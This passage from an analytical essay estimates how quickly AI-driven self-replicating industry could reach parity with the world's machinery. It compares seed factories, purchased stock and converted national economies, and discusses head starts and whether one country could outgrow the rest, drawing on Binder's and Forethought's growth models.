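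| 1 week | 19 million t | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2 months |
| 1 month | 84 million t | 19.7 | 6.4 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 Gt | 22.3 | 3.9 | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 1.0 Gt | 23.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 5.1 Gt | 25.6 | 0.5 | 2.7 years |

Fast systems skip the most doublings, but those doublings are short. The most time saved is 3.8 years, at a doubling time of about 2.7 years. A system that takes longer than 7.2 years to double reaches mass parity first.

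Matching the output of the world's industry instead of its mass would skip the last doublings, which are the hardest to complete. At output parity the system would make 0.7 Gt of machinery a year, whatever its doubling time. That takes about 0.6 Gt of steel a year, or 40 per cent of the steel people added to the stock in 2011. At 30 MJ/kg it also takes about 0.7 TW, a few per cent of the world's energy use. Even a system that doubled daily could therefore reach output parity before it needed more steel than the world makes, but only if other buyers gave up a large part of theirs.

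Losses of metal in the supply chain inflate both the 0.7 Gt and the 7.3 Gt, so they have little effect on the gap between output parity and mass parity. Growth in the world's industry also leaves the gap unchanged if yearly production and the stock grow at the same rate. Output parity with a single country comes sooner. A system that doubled yearly would match the footprint of China's new machinery in 2019, about 0.3 Gt, after 22 doublings.

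### What equal tonnage leaves out

The system could match the world's industry in tonnes of output without making the same things. The 0.7 Gt includes lorries, computers, medical instruments and office furniture, while a system growing as fast as it can makes mostly machine tools, metals and the equipment to produce them. Its owner would have to retool it before it could supply anything else.

That may not matter much if the owner can wait. Binder's model of a growing economy relies on the turnpike theorem from growth economics. It holds that a planner with a long enough horizon should first expand whatever mix of industries grows fastest, and switch to the product it wants only near the end. An actor who wants ten million vehicles therefore shouldn't start by making them. But the switch takes time, and for a system that doubles weekly, it could easily take longer than the last several doublings.

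A fast-growing system has good reason to build cheap machines that wear out quickly. If they last a quarter as long as ordinary ones, the system has to make four times the tonnage to provide the same years of service, which takes two more doublings.

Chips are the largest gap. If the system still imports 1 per cent of what it builds, it needs 7 million tonnes of parts a year at output parity, and its growth depends on whoever makes them. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader suggested that the most advanced chip plants might be the main obstacle to doubling the world's physical capital every year, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chip-making is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so such an economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. The reader doubted that spending could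 speed up such a complex sector. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up. Binder's answer is reasonable for an economy that already has chip plants, but a seed factory without any has no chip industry to expand.

The comparison also assumes that the system keeps all its output. At output parity it makes as much machinery as everybody else but uses all of it to grow. If its owner diverted 10 per cent to customers or an army, a system that would otherwise double yearly would have to weigh about 10 Gt, more than mass parity, to supply them with 0.7 Gt a year. Output parity therefore measures what the owner could supply by halting the system's growth, and an owner planning a war or a sale might do so.

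### Buying the first doublings

One per cent of the world's machinery is 73 million tonnes. An actor that already owned this much would need only 6.6 doublings to own as much as the whole world had in 2019.

| Starting point | Mass | Doublings to 7.3 Gt | Doublings to output parity, if each takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed factory | 100 t | 26.1 | 23.3 |
| 0.01 per cent of the world's machinery | 730,000 t | 13.3 | 10.4 |
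| 0.1 per cent | 7.3 million t | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| 1 per cent | 73 million t | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 per cent | 730 million t | 3.3 | 0.5 |

An actor that started with 1 per cent of the world's industry and doubled it every year would match the rest of the world's output of machinery in under four years, while the seed factory would take 23 years.

The actor could buy the 1 per cent over several years. If it bought 1 per cent of each year's new machinery, about 7 million tonnes, and its stock also doubled every year, it would own 73 million tonnes after three years and 7.3 Gt after nine and a half. The seed needs 19.5 years to reach 73 million tonnes.

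Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay on economic dominance, puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, which includes much more than machinery. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it would need nine doublings to own more than everyone else. In the essay's example, a company has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and nine months before a rival catches up, so its capital would have to double every month. Forethought originally bet against this happening soon after AGI, because the first doublings would probably take about a year each. In a later note, it called such fast growth more plausible because AI would by then have improved well beyond AGI.

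Buying would also be conspicuous, because one per cent of the world's machinery is about a tenth of a year's production, and machine makers, banks and governments would notice an order that large. But the seed would be too small to stand out in the statistics for two decades. The actor would also have to compete with other buyers. Binder expects that once AGI exists, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise at first.

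The actor also has to buy machines that help make more machines. Few bottling lines or hospital scanners do, so owning 73 million tonnes of them wouldn't let it double its stock.

### Converting a whole economy

A country that already has a large industry faces this problem on a bigger scale, because its factories are set up mostly to supply consumers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models how long the United States would take to change over. Binder divides the economy into 71 sectors, each limited by the equipment it has, and assumes that robots and AI can replace every worker from the first day. An imaginary planner decides where to invest but can't let consumption fall below its present level. Production methods stay the same.

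Machinery and metals grow quickly in this model, because America now makes little of either compared with what fast growth demands. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, as they are already a large sector and need a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the size of the economy. With no construction lag and all spare output reinvested, they grow as follows:

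| Output of utilities | Free labour (years) | Robots and computing at estimated cost (years) | The same, with equipment in use around the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Using equipment harder nearly halves the time the first doubling takes, while paying for robots barely changes the result. Later doublings are faster because by then the economy has shifted towards the industries that make machinery. In the round-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

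Realistic construction lags, which average about four to six months, raise the round-the-clock estimate for the first doubling back to about four years. If the economy also invests only half of its output and the lag is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Investing more than about 70 per cent makes no difference, because the machinery industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra investment. With 30 per cent invested and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

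All the results that include lags assume that equipment runs around the clock. If plants kept to their present hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years without any lag, and longer with construction time included. Binder also points out that investors might hesitate at first, which would lengthen the schedule, and that the economy will probably have moved towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten it.

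In the model, tearing down shops and offices and reusing the parts saves the planner a few months at most, even if it recovers an unrealistically large share of the materials. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in sectors that fast growth doesn't need. But most of the buildings and equipment still serve people whose living standards the planner has to maintain, and much of the rest is housing, which is no use for making machines. A small actor is less constrained because it can buy machine tools without buying houses.

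Converting existing industry, even slowly, is still much faster than starting with a small factory. The United States would need 2.7 doublings of its 1.1 Gt of machinery to match the world's 2019 total. If its machinery grew only as fast as its electricity, with half of output invested and a six-month lag, that would take seven or eight years. A 100-tonne seed that doubled yearly would weigh less than 26,000 tonnes by then.

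### AI-directed workers

Existing industry might also grow before anybody builds many robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect a first stage in which AI directs human workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just the ones in their phones, and AI would advise each of them as they worked, improve the layout of factories and coordinate large projects.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a gain of about 2 times from more productive workers, 3 times from better-run firms and 2 times from office workers moving into manual jobs, for a combined gain of roughly 10 times. The first figure comes partly from studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second is based on top firms being about three times as productive as the average firm. They are unsure of all these numbers.

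A tenfold rise in output with the same machinery would give the owner the equivalent of 3.3 doublings of mass, but it seems unlikely. Twice as many manual workers would need more tools, and a firm can be more productive than its rivals because it has better equipment, which AI can't supply by giving advice. In the data Binder uses for utilization, American utilities already run about 140 of the 168 hours in a week, so they couldn't come close to producing ten times as much without new power stations. Better direction would probably help most where machines now stand idle most of the week, such as on construction sites and in mines, which work about 40 and 46 hours a week.

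A small actor would benefit from this stage mainly by starting earlier. It could hire people to run its first machines and replace them with robots later. But that only works while the actor is small, because the labour supply doesn't double every year.

### What a head start is worth

If output doubles every T years, an actor with a head start of L years produces 2^(L/T) times as much as its rival. In Binder's example, output doubles every year, so an actor two years ahead produces four times as much. If output doubled every four to eight months, the central estimate in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, the same actor would produce 8 to 64 times as much. At the recent pace of national economies, which have doubled about every 30 years, it would produce 5 per cent more.

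Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The 30 years presumably comes from the same historical doubling time. The comparison is doubtful for the kind of growth Binder describes, which requires no new technology. An economy with four times as many factories of 2017 design can make four times as many shells, but its technology isn't 60 years ahead. To gain a technological lead, it would have to use the extra output for research.

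The factor of four also assumes that both sides start at the same size. America's machinery weighs 11 million times as much as a 100-tonne seed, a gap of 23.4 doublings. If both doubled yearly, the seed would need a head start of more than 23 years to match America's mass. If both doubled monthly, two years would be enough. So a lead of a year or two could be decisive between two large countries, but it helps the owner of a seed only if the seed doubles very quickly.

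### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. An economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. Forethought argues that this could change after AGI, because output could then buy more labour, labour would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise with the size of the economy. The essay's simplest version is

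Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(k × Y₀), so the formula has to fail before then, but the larger economy gets there first. Take an economy of size 8 and another of size 1. Halfway to the point where the larger one would become infinite, it has doubled to 16 while the smaller has reached only 1.07, so the ratio has risen from 8 to 15. Nine-tenths of the way there, it is about 71.

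This argument favours whoever is already largest. If growth depends on an actor's own size, a 100-tonne seed factory grows much more slowly than an actor with a billion tonnes, and falls further behind.

Trade weakens it even for large countries. If all the other countries trade with one another, a country with 25 per cent of world output would lose to a bloc with 75 per cent, so it would need more than half. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

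No country makes everything it needs, and chips are again the clearest example. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third everywhere, but thinks a country that doubled its output every year or faster would soon recover. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that the leader has to make each discovery, whereas followers can buy a robot, take it apart and copy it. American AI companies would also earn most by selling their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. An AI in California might direct workers in Germany to build robots in German factories, and those robots would stay in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.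 It is unsure whether any government would make that effort, and it sets aside the possibility that other countries would respond with force.

In a forum discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that secrets would leak less once AI systems replaced the people who know them. The commenter thinks a much smaller country could then outgrow everyone if it had a large head start in AI and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Those conditions are demanding. A small country would depend on imports for years, so an embargo would be the obvious response.

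Governments could also restrict the technology at home. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against very fast growth, says regulation could prevent growth from speeding up tenfold. Binder expects regulation to delay the build-out but not to stop it. That is plausible over decades, but an export ban could be enough to stop the build-out during the few years in which an actor was buying its first per cent of the world's machinery.

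People also consume much of what they produce. Binder's 20-month doubling time allows for this by assuming that the economy reinvests half its output, and the goods people consume would double just as fast. One reader of his series asked who would buy all the output if people remained in control, and another replied that rival powers could spend any amount on an arms race. Binder likewise expects competition to keep reinvestment high. He calculates that if two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have twice the second's production after two years.

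A small actor with few people to support could reinvest nearly all its output, which gives it an advantage over a country with voters. If its industry doubled every 12 months while the rest of the world's doubled every 20, it would still need about 65 years to catch up from a seed of 100 tonnes, or about 17 years if it began with 1 per cent of the world's machinery.
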